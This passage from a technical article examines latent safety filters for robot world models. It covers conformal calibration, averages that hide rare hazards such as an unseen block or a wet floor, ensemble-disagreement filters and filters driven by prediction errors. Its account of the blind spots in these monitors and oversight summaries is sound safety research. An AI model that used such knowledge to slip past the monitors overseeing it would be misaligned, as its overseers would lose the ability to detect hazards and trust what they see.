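Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels. The simplest leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on the planner's latent. The second adds label prediction to the world model's training. The third also leaves the world model unchanged but trains a separate safety encoder on the labels, for use only by the filter. All three designs used the same planner, and the ball braked whenever the filter rejected an action.

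The log contained 3,000 runs of 60 random actions each. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards, and 16.8% of actions did. The table shows the results with δ = 2%.

| Measure | Planner's latent | Labels added to world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs in the same cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
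| Scene pairs the filter told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's latent contains almost no trace of the block. The typical distance between the latents of two paired scenes was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes. The filter treated both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116. Since the images show the block, the encoder must have discarded that information. The encoder was trained with a form of the action reconstruction proposed by Toso and colleagues, which helps an encoder keep information about what the actions can change. The ball can't move the block, so the result fits the earlier concern that such training wouldn't preserve information about the wet floor.

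Adding labels to the world model's training made little difference. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the separate encoder also had a different architecture, a much smaller latent and an extra training target. The first two designs had only one training run each.

The refusal rate depends on the classifier as well as the latent. The same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full state, including the block's position. That is more than it refused with the separate encoder, even though the full state leaves nothing out. A lower refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a latent contains more safety information, and the paired scenes are better evidence of that.

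With the separate encoder's filter, 7% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 4% for the planner's latent, 1% for the latent with added labels and 48% without any filter. The other two filters avoided more collisions partly by stopping the planner, which got stuck in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal. For the runs with the planner, the separate encoder used a different classifier, which told apart 79% of the scene pairs instead of 86%.

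A separate safety encoder can't recover information missing from the observations. It also doesn't change the planner's world model, so the planner keeps proposing routes through the block, and an overseer who reads the planner's latent still can't see the block. A summary for the overseer would have to use the safety encoder too.

### An average that hides one kind of hazard

All three filters stayed, at least approximately, within the limit that conformal calibration guarantees. But that limit applies to the average across hazards, and the results were very different for hazards that the block caused.

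| Hazards accepted | Planner's latent | Labels added to world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

With the planner's latent, the filter accepted more than one in seven of the hazards that weren't visible to it. The average across all hazards stayed low because walls caused most of them, and the ball's position is enough to predict wall hazards.

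The hospital could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it records 1,000 hazards, of which 980 are near-collisions with carts and 20 are loads exposed to a wet floor. A filter that catches every near-collision but misses every wet-floor hazard accepts 2% of the hazards. An overseer who knew only that figure would have no reason to worry about wet floors.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) describes the same problem in models that predict the properties of molecules. Calibration met its target of covering 90% of cases overall, but covered as little as 38.9% of the rarer class. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class fixed this. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) explains that no method can guarantee the target rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data. The usual compromise is to guarantee it for groups of cases.

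For a safety filter, the groups would be kinds of hazard. The filter doesn't know in advance which kind it is facing, so it would have to use the strictest threshold for every action. Calibrating it to a 2% limit would also require at least 49 recorded hazards of each kind. Calibration can't make the planner's latent show the block, so it could reduce the 15.3% only by refusing more actions, whether or not a block was in the way.

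### Cells, actions and labels

The overlap depends on cell size. It is 100% if the whole log is one cell and 0% if every transition has its own cell. Mootz and colleagues sorted the latents into 100 groups and the actions into nine, then repeated the count with fewer and with more groups of latents.

| Groups of latents | Planner's latent | Labels added to world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
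|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97–100% | 100% | 52–54% |
| 100 | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| 200 | 84–86% | 78–81% | 37% |

The separate encoder has the lowest overlap in every row, but the order of the other two varies between rows. Small differences between encoders therefore mean little, as does a single overlap figure reported without the cell size.

Label errors can also distort the result, because a cell counts as contaminated if even one of its transitions is labeled a hazard. With 100 groups of latents, a cell contains about 107 transitions on average. If 1% of safe transitions were randomly mislabeled as hazards, about two-thirds of otherwise clean cells of that size would count as contaminated.

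The share of hazards a filter accepts also depends on how the logged actions were chosen. The calibration hazards came from random actions, but a planner chooses actions to reach its goal and may meet a different mix of hazards. If half of the hazards a planner proposes involved the block, and the acceptance rate for each kind of hazard stayed the same, the filter on the planner's latent would accept about 8% of all hazards, four times the limit. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to a planner's own actions for future work.

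Recalibrating on the planner's actions is complicated because a new threshold changes what the robot does and therefore which hazards it meets. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a similar circular dependence when people or vehicles react to the robot. One response, in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), is to set the threshold first and then run a second statistical check on the complete system's behavior. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead starts with a policy whose risk people already accept and uses its data to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it.

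Finally, these tests can find only hazards that someone has labeled. If the hospital labels collisions but not exposed loads, the 8-state model could have an overlap of 0. Hazard definitions are easy to get wrong even in a simple maze. Mootz and colleagues' training labels counted contacts while the ball was braking but not during an action, which they corrected for the evaluation.

### Hazards that nobody has labeled

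A filter can treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous without identifying what might go wrong in them. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train several networks to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to be similar where there was plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere. If the predictions for an action differ strongly, the filter treats the result as a failure that it should avoid.

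In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with a filter that avoided only the labeled failures, and 20% with one that also avoided disagreement. The share of trials it didn't finish rose from 1% to 8%.

Conformal calibration limits how often the filter raises an alarm in familiar situations. It can't guarantee that the filter will notice unfamiliar ones, because the engineers have no examples of them. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations. For example, if the encoder discards whether the floor is wet, all the networks can agree on the next latent in either case.

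Disagreement between the networks can also fade as predictions get worse. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used type of world model on four simulated movement tasks, with predictions 50 steps ahead. When the model started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted toward familiar latents, where the networks agreed, even though these no longer matched the body's actual state.

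### Caution based on prediction errors

A robot can check its world model more directly by comparing each prediction with what happens next. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the prediction errors to make a safety filter more cautious. After each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent and the one the encoder computes from the new observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, then searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the filter overrides the planner.

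The filter sets the radius using adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts to errors as they occur. The radius is a percentile of past errors, starting at the 80th in the robot-arm experiments. The percentile rose by 4 points each time an error exceeded the radius and fell by 1 each time it didn't. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. An upper limit, calibrated on earlier recordings, stops the radius from growing so large that the filter blocks everything. The radius starts at this limit because the filter has few past errors to use at first.

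Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a simulated car that, in a slippery area, moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the area, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle. A filter based on disagreement between networks barely reacted, and the car crashed.

A car with the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) did the same. That filter adjusts its threshold when the learned safety value proves too optimistic. But the safety value came from the same faulty world model, so the filter detected no error for several steps after the car sped up.

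In another test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. When its camera images arrived late, the filter based on prediction errors prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter. The disagreement filter worked well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, because it detected that this action was unfamiliar. In a simulated task with altered timing, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures but often left the robot stuck.

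The formal guarantee is weak. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of steps, where T is the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47% of steps. The guarantee covers errors in the latent, not accidents. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal say that their method does not formally guarantee safety.

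A monitor like this can detect a problem only after it has affected the latent. If the hospital robot's wheels slip on a wet floor, its position will differ from the prediction, and the filter can be more conservative for the rest of the trip, but by then the load is already in the wet corridor. If the water spoils the load without changing the latents, the predictions stay accurate, and neither the filter nor any other monitor that uses only latents and actions will detect the damage.
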